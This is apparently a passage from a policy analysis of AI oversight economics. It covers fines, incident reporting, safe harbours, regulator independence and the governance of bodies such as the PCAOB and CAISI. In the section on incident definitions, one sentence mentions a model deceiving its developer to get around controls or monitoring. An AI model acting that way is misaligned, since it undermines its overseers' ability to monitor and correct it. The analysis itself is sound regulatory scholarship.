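The skilled auditor in the earlier example scores 7 on average when diligent and 6 when slack. The regulator wants to keep it in either case, so the auditor has little reason to fear dismissal. The regulator could instead fine any auditor that scores below 6.5. Diligence would then cut the skilled auditor's risk of a fine from 69 to 31 per cent, so a fine of $790,000 would be enough to justify the $300,000 cost of thorough work. The regulator could still renew the designation of an auditor it had fined.

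Auditors also have more reason to believe this threat, because carrying it out costs the public little. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, writes the social cost of a punishment as b times its cost to the offender. For a fine, b is about zero, because other people receive what the offender pays. For prison, b is above 1, because taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. Dismissing a scarce auditor is more like prison. In the earlier examples, losing its designation costs an auditor $2 million and replacing the auditor costs the public $5 million, so the total is $7 million and b is 3.5.

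A diligent auditor will still pay the fine 31 per cent of the time through bad luck, at an average cost of about $240,000 per audit. Its fee has to cover this cost, or good auditors may leave for other work. An unskilled auditor scores only 1 on average even when diligent, so it would pay the fine almost every time and probably leave the market. A fine based on results can therefore change who does the audits even if the regulator dismisses nobody.

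### Becker's condition and the legal ceilings

Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. If Y is the offender's income from the offence, f the fine and p the probability of conviction, the expected benefit is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values each amount. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this comes to Y − pf, so a fine deters the offence if

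p × f > Y.

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and the regulator detects such breaches 20 per cent of the time. To deter the breach, the fine must exceed $10 million / 0.2, or $50 million. If the regulator also confiscates the $10 million whenever it detects the breach, the fine need only exceed $40 million.

The legal limits on penalties are very different in the United States and Europe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) limits them to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's legislators cut their state's limits to the same amounts, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the limit for providers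 of general-purpose AI models as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

The table shows the largest gain that each ceiling could deter.

| Ceiling | Largest fine | If regulators detect 20% of breaches | If they detect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and New York, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 | $500,000 |
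| Illinois and New York, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 | $1.5 million |
| New York before the cut, later violation | $30 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| EU, turnover of €100 million | €15 million | €3 million | €7.5 million |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €120 million | €300 million |

A single fine in Illinois or New York could not deter the $10 million breach even if regulators detected every case. The Illinois Attorney General could try to count one early release as several violations. Eighteen violations, one at $1 million and 17 at $3 million, would come to $52 million, but a court would have to accept that count.

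Besides fines, a developer caught in a breach may face lawsuits and lose customers. The Illinois law doesn't create a right to sue over violations, but it leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. If detection would cost the developer $45 million in lawsuits and lost business, the fine need only exceed $5 million. That amount is within the EU ceiling but above the state ceilings.

Becker also points out that a government can save money by checking less often and fining more heavily, because halving the detection rate and doubling the fine leaves the average penalty unchanged. A regulator that already imposes the largest fine the law allows can't do this, so it can increase deterrence only by detecting more breaches. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in US states, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of punishment. Companies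 may respond differently from individual offenders, but these findings are another reason to spend money on detection.

### When fines are too small or distort the record

A low cap on fines can force the regulator to use the retention decision as a punishment. Suppose the law limits the fine on the skilled auditor to $250,000. Diligence cuts the auditor's risk of paying the fine by 38 percentage points, which provides about $96,000 of the $300,000 incentive needed. The threat of dismissal must provide the other $204,000. If the auditor's designation is worth $2 million, diligence must also cut its risk of dismissal by about ten percentage points, so the regulator would have to be willing to dismiss auditors it would rather keep.

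The same problem arises when an auditor can't pay a fine. A $790,000 fine would bankrupt a firm with $500,000 in assets, and the regulator would lose a skilled auditor just as if it had dismissed the firm. Withholding part of the fee until reviewers have checked the audit avoids this, because the auditor hasn't yet received the money. Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the results of the audit. That rule stops a developer from paying more for a clean report, but it probably still allows a regulator to withhold money for poor work.

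The Illinois law has a more basic gap because it imposes civil penalties only on developers. An auditor that skips half of its tests faces no fine under it.

Fines that work can also make the record less informative, because they can lead opportunistic auditors to work as thoroughly as conscientious ones. This may not matter while the regulator can check their work, since it gets thorough audits either way. It matters more if the regulator later relies on the same auditors for something it can't check, such as judging whether a developer's staff are being candid.

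### Fines for incidents and fines for careless conduct

A regulator can fine developers whenever a serious incident happens, or only when it finds they were careless. Suppose being careful costs a developer an extra $10 million a year and cuts its yearly risk of an incident from 30 to 10 per cent. Suppose also that investigators recognise careless conduct 75 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse a careful developer 5 per cent of the time.

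| What leads to a fine | Risk if careless | Risk if careful | Fine needed | Average yearly cost to a careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious incident | 30% | 10% | $50 million | $5 million |
| An annual inspection that finds carelessness | 75% | 5% | $14.3 million | $0.7 million |
| An incident, if investigators then find carelessness | 22.5% | 0.5% | $45.5 million | $0.2 million |

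Fining every incident costs careful developers more than the other penalties do, because one in ten of them has an incident each year through bad luck. It also works badly for rare disasters. If the annual risk of a disaster were 0.3 per cent for careless developers and 0.1 per cent for careful ones, the fine would have to be $5 billion. With annual inspections, the fine would still be $14.3 million, because inspectors don't have to wait for a disaster.

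One important advantage of fines for incidents is that the regulator doesn't need to know what a careful developer would do. Fines give the developer a reason to take any precaution that reduces incidents, including ones no official has thought of. If the regulator penalises only departures from a list of precautions, a developer can follow the list and ignore all other precautions.

The European Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, such as failing to supply information or to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect careful providers from mistaken fines but make fines slower.

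Illinois also mostly penalises conduct, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. As the National Law Review notes, companies therefore risk penalties if their practices differ from what they published. This risk also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises 100 tests and runs 90 breaks the rule, but it would have complied if it had promised and run only 50. The law lists subjects that every framework must cover, but leaves developers considerable freedom to decide how strict to be.

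The theoretical paper *Social Norms and Legal Design* gives another argument for penalising fault, which is that fault-based rules tend to make better use of people's concern for their reputation and self-image than rules that punish every harmful outcome. When investigating fault is fairly cheap and convictions would be rare, the best legal standard matches the existing social norm. Matching the norm is difficult in AI while developers still disagree about basic matters such as when to disclose an incident.

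### How fines encourage concealment

A developer that discovers an incident before anyone else can choose whether to report it. Let F be the penalty if it reports, q the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident, and H the extra penalty for hiding it. Reporting costs F, and hiding costs q × (F + H) on average. The developer is therefore better off reporting if

H ≥ F × (1 − q) / q.

If the penalty is the same whether or not the developer reports, the extra penalty for hiding, H, is zero and hiding is always cheaper. With a penalty of $1 million and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, H has to be at least $4 million for reporting to cost no more than hiding on average.

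The Illinois law penalises developers for failing to report a critical safety incident, but not simply for having one. A developer that followed the rules therefore avoids a fine by reporting. Suppose, however, that the incident happened because the developer ignored its own framework. If it reports the incident, it could pay $1 million. If it hides the incident and the Attorney General finds out, it could pay another $3 million for failing to report, or $4 million in total, assuming a court treats that failure as a later violation. At a 20 per cent chance of discovery, hiding the incident costs $800,000 on average, so the developer saves money by keeping quiet. The regulator is then least likely to hear about the incidents that best reveal a poor developer.

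The damage to a developer's business may matter more than either fine. If news of the incident would cost the developer $20 million in sales, reporting publicly costs $21 million and hiding costs an average of $4.8 million. Illinois reduces the incentive to hide incidents by exempting incident reports from its freedom of information law. The state will publish only anonymised totals each year, so developers have less to fear from reporting, but a hospital choosing between them learns almost nothing. New York's law expands access to such reports, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Wider access helps customers choose but may make developers more reluctant to report.

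In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened, so a developer that never reads its test logs may never have to report anything. Requiring developers to search their logs, and penalizing those that don't, would help.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the intrusions of summer 2026, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

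### Safe harbours and the example of aviation

A safe harbour reduces or cancels the penalty for someone who meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. In the $10 million example, a developer that hides its breach risks a 20 per cent chance of a $50 million fine, or $10 million on average. If the regulator fined developers that report themselves slightly less than $10 million, they would prefer to report but would still lose nearly everything they gained from the breach. The regulator would also save the cost of an investigation. Full forgiveness would let developers profit by breaking the rule and then reporting it, because they would keep the $10 million.

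Complete protection makes more sense for honest mistakes, from which the developer gained nothing. However, these are hard to tell from carelessness that saved money. Illinois law protects statements about risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it sets no discount for developers that report their own breaches. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, and the Attorney General can seek less than the maximum.

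A regulator can be lenient with a company and still punish the people responsible. Angelucci and Han model an authority that wants to deter both employees and their employers. They find that it should partly reduce the penalty for an employer that reports its employees' misconduct, but punish those employees fully. Employees then face a greater risk if they break the rules and keep quiet. American and European schemes often protect the employees too. Under Angelucci and Han's approach, a developer that reported a manager for ordering staff to skip safety tests would pay a smaller fine, but its report wouldn't protect the manager.

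Aviation regulators have used safe harbours for decades. In the United States, the space agency NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA can't punish pilots itself, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns.

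In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential, largely penalty-free reporting for aviation staff. Within a year, annual reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 to several hundred. Most of the increase almost certainly came from controllers reporting incidents they would previously have kept quiet for fear of punishment, rather than from greater carelessness.

Neither example proves that safe harbours prevent accidents. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment have also improved. AI reports would also be harder to anonymise than pilots' reports. There are many thousands of pilots but only seven frontier developers, so a detailed report from a developer may be easy to recognise. An AI scheme would need stricter limits on who could read the reports, or enough legal protection that developers would report even if others could guess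 who they were.

A safe harbour also needs a deadline, or a developer could wait to see whether anyone else discovers the incident. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, while The Paypers reports that California's developer law allows 15 days. A short deadline is reasonable if the first report can be brief. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description, and lets the developer amend its report later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

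### Agents who would comply anyway

The calculations so far assume that developers and auditors behave well only when it is in their interest. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge questions how often principals should start from that assumption. Her paper *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009) contrasts a sanctions model with a selection model, in which the agent already shares the principal's objectives. The principal then doesn't rely on monitoring or punishment, and the agent accounts for its work by explaining its decisions or discussing them with the principal. Mansbridge argues that people who demand ever more accountability and transparency routinely assume the sanctions model. She also accepts that agents' motives are always mixed.

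The philosopher Philip Pettit applied similar reasoning to institutions in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996). He argued that designers should begin with the people who comply for good reasons, not with the worst offenders. Designers, he wrote, should first look for ways to screen people, then choose sanctions that do not undermine the motives of those who already comply, and keep severe penalties for the few who respond to nothing else.

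Heavy sanctions could lead staff who were proud of finding flaws to do only what protects them from a fine. A conscientious auditor may also leave if it expects to be fined for bad luck. A $3 million fine in 10 per cent of audits would cost careful auditors an average of $300,000 per audit, and the best testers could avoid that risk by taking a job at a developer.

Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how many auditors are already well motivated. Suppose 90 out of 100 would do thorough work without any threat, and heavy fines would make the other ten do so too. If no replacements are available, the fines reduce the number of thorough auditors only if more than ten of the 90 leave. If 98 were already well motivated, the fines would reduce that number if more than two left. The case for relying on selection is therefore strongest when screening has already excluded most opportunists.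 AI auditing doesn't yet have such screening.

The best-known evidence that fines can backfire comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of them introduced a fine of a few dollars for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. Becker's condition would also predict that such a small fine deters few people, though not that lateness would rise. The experiment is therefore a stronger warning about small fines than about large ones. A developer might likewise treat a $1 million penalty as the price of an early release.

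Other evidence favours incentives. The repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment evidently did not destroy auditors' willingness to be honest, since the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system. However, the experiment did not test heavy fines. The crime studies that Becker cites suggest that punishment deters offenders, but they provide little evidence about people who would have behaved well anyway. None of this research shows how many good AI auditors would leave if fines were large.

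### Graduated enforcement

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to keep severe penalties without using them on everyone. A regulator usually starts with persuasion, at the bottom of a pyramid of responses. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Well-motivated companies should rarely experience more than persuasion, while opportunists know what will happen if they keep refusing to cooperate.

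An agent's response to a mild penalty can also help the regulator judge whether the agent is good or poor. Suppose 80 per cent of good auditors and 30 per cent of poor ones would correct a problem by the first deadline. If an auditor misses that deadline, the probability that it is good falls from 50 to 22 per cent. Poor auditors may learn to respond promptly, which makes the test less informative but still gets the problem fixed.

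A weakness of Ayres and Braithwaite's approach is that a warning doesn't take away what the offender has gained. If regulators detect 20 per cent of breaches, a developer commits five on average by the time one is detected. If it gains $10 million from each, it will have made $50 million before receiving even a warning. The approach therefore suits small or accidental failures better than profitable, deliberate ones. A regulator should start higher up the pyramid when a developer has hidden an incident, or when the next failure could be catastrophic.

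The approach also depends on a credible threat of the most severe penalty, which the shortage of auditors and developers weakens. Illinois has two levels of fine but no power to suspend an auditor. The EU has more steps for developers, from talks and binding commitments to fines and withdrawal of a model. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments when it sets a fine, which gives developers a reason to cooperate early.

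### One failed audit, step by step

Suppose the regulator in the water-utility case can legally use all these measures. It finds that the auditor's staff knew about the criminals' technique but skipped the relevant tests to finish on time.

The auditor has three days to correct its report, withdraw its conclusion about the safeguards and warn everyone who relied on it. It also has to list any other audits in which it skipped similar tests. If the regulator has reason to think other clients are at risk, it limits the auditor's new cybersecurity work during the investigation.

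Over the next month, the auditor performs the missing tests and pays their $300,000 cost, which it had saved by skipping them. A second team repeats a sample of the tests, because the auditor now has a strong incentive to find that the rest of its work was sound.

The regulator then sets the fine. In the earlier example, reviewers examined one audit in five and recognised 75 per cent of the careless ones they examined, so a careless auditor had a 15 per cent chance of detection. Detection therefore has to cost the auditor $300,000 / 0.15, or $2 million, to remove the expected gain from carelessness. Repeating the tests costs $300,000, so the fine is $1.7 million. The auditor's designation is worth $2 million in future profit, so it would rather pay than leave. If it had confessed before the attack, repeating the tests would have been a sufficient penalty, because $300,000 is also its expected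 penalty for keeping quiet.

If the auditor misses the deadline or the second team finds more gaps, the regulator suspends the auditor from cybersecurity work. The suspension protects clients and ends once the auditor fixes the problem. It extends to the auditor's other work only if the investigation reveals dishonesty or another general fault.

Finally, the regulator reviews the auditor's designation by checking five earlier audits, chosen at random from those with similarly tight deadlines. Suppose habitually careless auditors skip required tests in half of such audits, normally careful auditors do so in 5 per cent, and this auditor was equally likely to be either kind before the failed audit. The failed audit alone lowers the probability that the auditor is normally careful to 9 per cent. If all five earlier audits were complete, that probability rises to 71 per cent, and the regulator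 should keep the auditor if a replacement would have only a 50 per cent chance of being careful. If two of the five also had missing tests, the probability falls below 1 per cent, and the regulator should look for a replacement. The auditor owes the same $1.7 million for the failed audit in either case.

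## Choosing and keeping the oversight bodies

After the regulator in the water-utility case decides whether to keep the auditor, someone else has to decide whether to keep the regulator. A designation body, like an auditor, has a hidden type: its staff may be good or bad at recognising skilled auditors, and may or may not be willing to refuse a well-connected auditor.

A legislature has little evidence of either trait, because a designation body's successes are mostly harms that didn't happen. Suppose auditors examine 24 models a year, half of which have a serious flaw. The auditors chosen by a good designation body miss 20 per cent of these flaws, and those chosen by a poor one miss 40 per cent. If 5 per cent of missed flaws lead to a public incident, the good body will have no incidents in 89 per cent of years and the poor one in 78 per cent. Four years without an incident would raise the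 probability that a body is good from 50 to only 62 per cent.

### Removal or insulation

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when the public should be able to remove an official. Their model compares "politicians", who must stand for re-election, with "judges", who keep their posts whatever they decide. Most of their analysis of judges also applies to appointed officials with secure jobs.

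In the model, an official chooses between two actions in each of two terms and knows which one is right. The public knows only that one of them, the popular action, is right with probability p > 1/2. The official shares the public's interests with probability π and otherwise prefers the wrong action. Officials care about getting the decision they prefer and about staying in office.

Suppose that after the attack on the utility, most people want the regulator to dismiss the auditor. Assume that the popular choice is right in 60 per cent of such cases and that 70 per cent of officials share the public's interests.

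| Who decides | Right decisions, first term | Right decisions, second term |
|---|---|---|
| An official nobody can remove | 70% | 70% |
| A removable official who cares more about the decision | 70% | 74% |
| A removable official who cares more about the job | 60% | 70% |
| The public itself | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, the threat of removal helps because officials still choose what they prefer, so the public can replace those whose choices make them look untrustworthy. In the third row, every official makes the popular choice to keep the job, which economists call pandering. Pandering makes the first decision worse and, like any pooling, leaves the public with no evidence about whom to keep.

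The result changes if the public may learn before the election whether the decision was right. Let q be the chance that it learns this, and δ the value of staying in office relative to the value of getting one's way. If δ is above 1, complete pandering is possible only when

δ × (1 − 2q) ≥ 1,

and officials always make the right decision in the first term when δ × q > 1. If staying in office is worth twice as much as getting one's way, officials may pander completely when q is below 25 per cent, but always choose correctly when it is above 50 per cent. In between, only some officials with the wrong preferences behave well. So removal improves decisions when feedback is fast, and can make them worse when it is slow.

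The threat of removal can also discourage officials from investigating. Suppose an official values making the right decision as much as $100,000 of income, and investigating takes $20,000 worth of effort. 40 per cent of the time, investigating would show that the popular choice is wrong. An official with a secure job investigates, because the average gain of $40,000 is more than the effort is worth. A removable official would also lose the job for making an unpopular choice. If the job is worth more than $50,000, that official does better to skip the investigation and make the popular choice.

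Maskin and Tirole conclude that insulating officials from removal is most useful when the public knows little about the right action, information is hard to get and feedback is slow. All three conditions apply to judging AI auditors. They also argue that elected officials should make the most important decisions and that officials nobody can remove should have less discretion. A legislature could therefore decide which models need an audit and how much risk is acceptable, and let an insulated body decide which auditors are good enough.

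The evidence is suggestive. Maskin and Tirole cite Besley and Payne, who found that people file more employment-discrimination cases in US states where judges face re-election. They also cite Besley and Coate, who found that households pay less for electricity in states that elect their regulators. Lower prices might reflect pandering, but they might also mean that elected regulators resist the industry better. The model leaves out supervisors, who stand between the public and most appointed officials. A governor may know more about a designation body than voters do, but may also want different things from it than they do.

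### What a legislature should watch

Liu (2026), in *Motivating Careerists*, adds that officials must carry out decisions as well as make them. In Liu's model, an official either leaves things as they are or starts a reform and then chooses how hard to work on it. An unsound reform always fails, and a sound one is more likely to succeed with more effort. Some officials want a sound reform to succeed, while others would rather change nothing.

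Suppose the head of a designation body is considering hidden tests for auditors. The table uses one set of values that satisfies Liu's assumptions.

| What the legislature sees | Head who wants success | Head who wants no change | Who keeps the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | Always starts; sound reforms succeed 20% of the time | Always starts, makes no effort | Everyone |
| The decision and the result | Starts only sound reforms; 80% succeed | Starts only sound reforms; 60% succeed | Those whose reform succeeds |
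| The decision, the result and the effort | Starts only sound reforms and works hard enough that all succeed | Never starts | Those who visibly work hard |

In the first row, officials announce reforms for show. Letting the legislature see results corrects this, because heads who want success achieve it more often, so the legislature has a reason to keep those who succeed and replace those who fail. But the legislature then also replaces heads who rightly decided that a reform was unsound.

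If the legislature also sees effort, it finds failure harder to punish. When a head works hard and fails through bad luck, the legislature still thinks well of the head and doesn't want to replace them. Fearon's credibility problem therefore returns, and heads work to look diligent. With the values above, there is also a second equilibrium in which every head starts a reform, even an unsound one, and makes the same visible effort.

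Which arrangement is better depends partly on how many heads want reforms to succeed. Suppose a failed reform does as much harm as a successful one does good. If half the heads want success, watching effort gives slightly better results on average for sound reforms, because those heads then always succeed, and that outweighs the loss of the reluctant heads' reforms. If only one in five wants success, watching results alone is better, because it gives the reluctant majority a reason to try.

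Liu also disputes part of Maskin and Tirole's case for insulating officials, because officials with secure jobs have less reason to carry out a reform well. This objection applies only if results arrive before the legislature decides whether to keep the officials. Otherwise, the first row of the table applies, and officials keep their jobs for starting a reform that may never work.

### Terms, reappointment and removal

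A term should last long enough for evidence about an official's decisions to appear. Suppose each year brings a 10 per cent chance of clear evidence about whether a decision was right, and officials again value staying in office twice as much as getting their way. A two-year term gives a 19 per cent chance of such evidence, so officials may pander. A seven-year term gives a 52 per cent chance, enough to make the right decision the official's safest choice. If repeat audits raised the yearly chance to 30 per cent, two years would be enough. This is a rough guide, because Maskin and Tirole don't work out the best term for removable officials.

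Longer terms also reduce the need to train newcomers, but they prolong the damage from a bad appointment. A board with staggered terms spreads that risk over several people. Staggered terms must also be long to limit any one politician's influence. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a governor fills four seats in a four-year term. If the members serve ten-year terms and one term ends every second year, the governor fills only two.

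Officials who can't be reappointed have no reason to pander, but they also lose the incentive of keeping their jobs by doing good work. Maskin and Tirole briefly suggest a compromise in which an official serves a protected first term and then faces more frequent votes on renewal. A designation body's first renewal could come after a second team has repeated a sample of the audits done by auditors the body approved.

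Removal for cause means that a law lists the grounds for dismissing an official, such as hiding a financial interest or refusing to inspect a favoured auditor, and that a court can check whether they apply. Making an unpopular decision is not a ground for dismissal. The rule also protects honest officials who are bad at the job, so it needs to be combined with a fixed term.

The body should also publish its reasons for each decision, stated specifically enough that later evidence could contradict them. For example, "this auditor found nine of ten planted flaws" is more useful than "this auditor has a sound method". Liu's result suggests that legislators deciding on reappointment should focus on these reasons and on results, and look at drafts and internal discussions mainly when they suspect misconduct.

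### Four oversight bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints | Who funds | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | The SEC | Companies and broker-dealers, through a compulsory fee | The SEC, at will |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other original members | Meta, through a trust | The trust, if its trustees agree |
| California's Government Operations Agency | The governor appoints its head, and the state senate confirms | The state budget | The governor |
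| CAISI | The administration | The federal budget | The administration |

The PCAOB's income doesn't depend on any company's goodwill, but the SEC controls its membership and its budget. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025. In January 2026, the SEC appointed four new members and kept one. Members serve staggered terms, but two of those replaced still had time left, one until October 2026 and the other until October 2027, according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026).

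The SEC also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52 per cent, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42 per cent. The board's budget fell by 9 per cent to $362 million, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*. In Ho (2026), *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*, founding member Daniel Goelzer says the board became more political after the Supreme Court held that the SEC could remove members at will, because it became customary to replace them when political control of the SEC changed. He thinks lower pay will discourage people who mainly want the money, but also some qualified people who want to serve.

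None of this shows that the board's inspections have become worse. The SEC's power also lets it replace a board that performs badly, which would be hard if the board were fully insulated. But an audit firm that dislikes a strict board now has reason to wait for the next election, because the SEC under a new administration could replace the board.

Meta's Oversight Board is better protected against sudden dismissals. Kalkar and colleagues report that members have contracts with the trust's own legal entity and that the trustees serve fixed terms. But the board still depends on Meta for money. The trust's original sum was meant to last six years, and Meta tops it up periodically, as it did in May 2026. When the board will soon need another payment, it has a reason to avoid angering Meta, even if no member fears dismissal.

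California's agency has no track record as a designation body yet. The governor's control over it has already had one advantage, since Newsom was able to bring forward the deadline for its criteria. But he leaves office in January 2027 and the criteria are due that May, so his successor could appoint someone else to finish them. SB 813 sets out what the agency should look for in an auditor but doesn't make the agency an independent board.

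CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has had the most unstable year. It tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In April, its director, Collin Burns, lost his job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. A department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the outset, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

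By November, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still had no permanent director. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Without published research, outsiders can't tell which is happening.

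### Capture by industry, politicians and a shared outlook

An overseer is captured when it serves a narrower group instead of the public. The PCAOB offers only weak evidence of capture by industry, because either a good board or a captured one might have appointed its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis. He spent 40 years at the accounting firm EY, according to the PCAOB (2026), and Ho reports that observers expect the new board to reflect more of the profession's views. But he retired in 2019, and Congress originally wanted experienced auditors on the board.

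Industry can also influence the rules that an overseer applies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even an honest designation body would ignore many smaller harms if it applied this standard. Proposing a bill is ordinary lobbying, however, and companies sometimes lobby for stronger oversight, as OpenAI did when it asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

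The evidence for political control is stronger, because the SEC and the White House have removed people before their work could have revealed much about their ability. Political control isn't always capture, since voters may have wanted a different policy. Such control is more worrying when an overseer's superiors are in a dispute with a company the overseer tests. In June, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute over Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. If CAISI then criticised an Anthropic model, readers might wonder whether the criticism was technical or political.

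A shared outlook is the hardest kind of capture to detect because everyone involved may be honest. The earlier warning about a "monoculture" of AI evaluators and developers' staff also applies to overseers. If a designation body recruits from this group, it may approve auditors who look for the dangers its members already believe in. The warning is based on observation of the field, and nobody has measured how many flaws people miss because they share an outlook.

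Protection against one kind of capture can make another worse. Secure terms protect officials from politicians but leave a board with a narrow outlook in place for longer. Barring anyone who has worked for a developer reduces industry influence, but in a field this small it also excludes many of the people who could recognise a good auditor. Waiting periods and recusal from particular cases lose less expertise. Kalkar and colleagues recommend recusal for evaluators who own shares in the company they assess, or whose close relatives do, and the same rule would suit members of a designation body.

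### Oversight without a final overseer

A legislature can give several bodies limited powers and let each reveal the others' mistakes, so that it doesn't need an overseer it can trust completely. It could instead appoint a body to check the designation body, then another to check that one, and so on, without ever reaching such an overseer.

Kalkar and colleagues propose dividing oversight among several bodies. Lawmakers would decide which risks need an audit, and standards bodies would define good methods. The designation body would decide which auditors qualify, a fund administrator would assign the audits, and a separate authority would settle disputes over access to information. A panel of other auditors would review contested findings. A developer that wants a lenient report would then have to influence both which auditors qualify and how audits are assigned.

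The benefit of separating the bodies depends on how independent they are. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each of two bodies and needs to capture both. If the two outcomes are independent, it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it succeeds 5.5 per cent of the time, and if one captured official appoints both bodies, separation achieves almost nothing. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the fund administrator sits inside the designation body, so its governance has to be separate in practice. Separation also takes time, and when an audit fails, each body can blame another.

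Auditors will appeal when the designation body wrongly refuses them, but neither they nor developers that like lenient audits will appeal a wrongful approval. Over time, an appeals body that hears only from rejected auditors can make the standard more lenient. Customers, rival auditors and public-interest groups should therefore be able to challenge approvals too.

A legislature can compare designation bodies whose work overlaps. Suppose California and Connecticut each approve three auditors, and an outside examiner tests all six on the same 40 planted flaws. If California's auditors miss 30 per cent of the flaws and Connecticut's miss 15 per cent, the gap is probably not due to chance. California may have had weaker applicants, so the examiner should also test some of the firms that each state refused. A state auditor could test a designation body directly by submitting applications with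 known faults, such as a staff list that includes specialists who have already left the firm.

These reviewers need less supervision if they have no power to approve or dismiss anyone. Maskin and Tirole note that evaluation boards such as the GAO mainly raise the chance that the public learns whether a decision was right. They tentatively suggest that such monitors are usually unaccountable because a monitor worried about its own re-election might pander too. A poor monitor can still mislead people, but others with the same data can correct it. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors, which could also reveal which designation body keeps approving weak auditors.

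Outsiders need records that let them compare each auditor's conclusions with what happened later. The state should publish each auditor's name, the model and version it examined, the access it had and its conclusion, then add later incidents and the results of repeat audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing a statement on every evaluation, with its scope, result and limits, but giving legislators only anonymous totals about evaluators' performance. Those totals could show that 20 per cent of audits were deficient, but not that one auditor did most of the deficient audits or that the designation body renewed that auditor anyway.

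The law should also set publication dates, because an overseer can otherwise stop publishing when the results become embarrassing. In August, Congress had to ask why CAISI's reports had stopped appearing. With a legal deadline, a missing report would be a breach that a court could act on.

In the water-utility case, the regulator would publish its reasons for keeping the auditor, along with the results of the five earlier audits it checked. A second state could repeat one of those audits. If that state found missing tests that the regulator had overlooked, the legislature would have evidence against the regulator that it could use when the term of the regulator's head ended.
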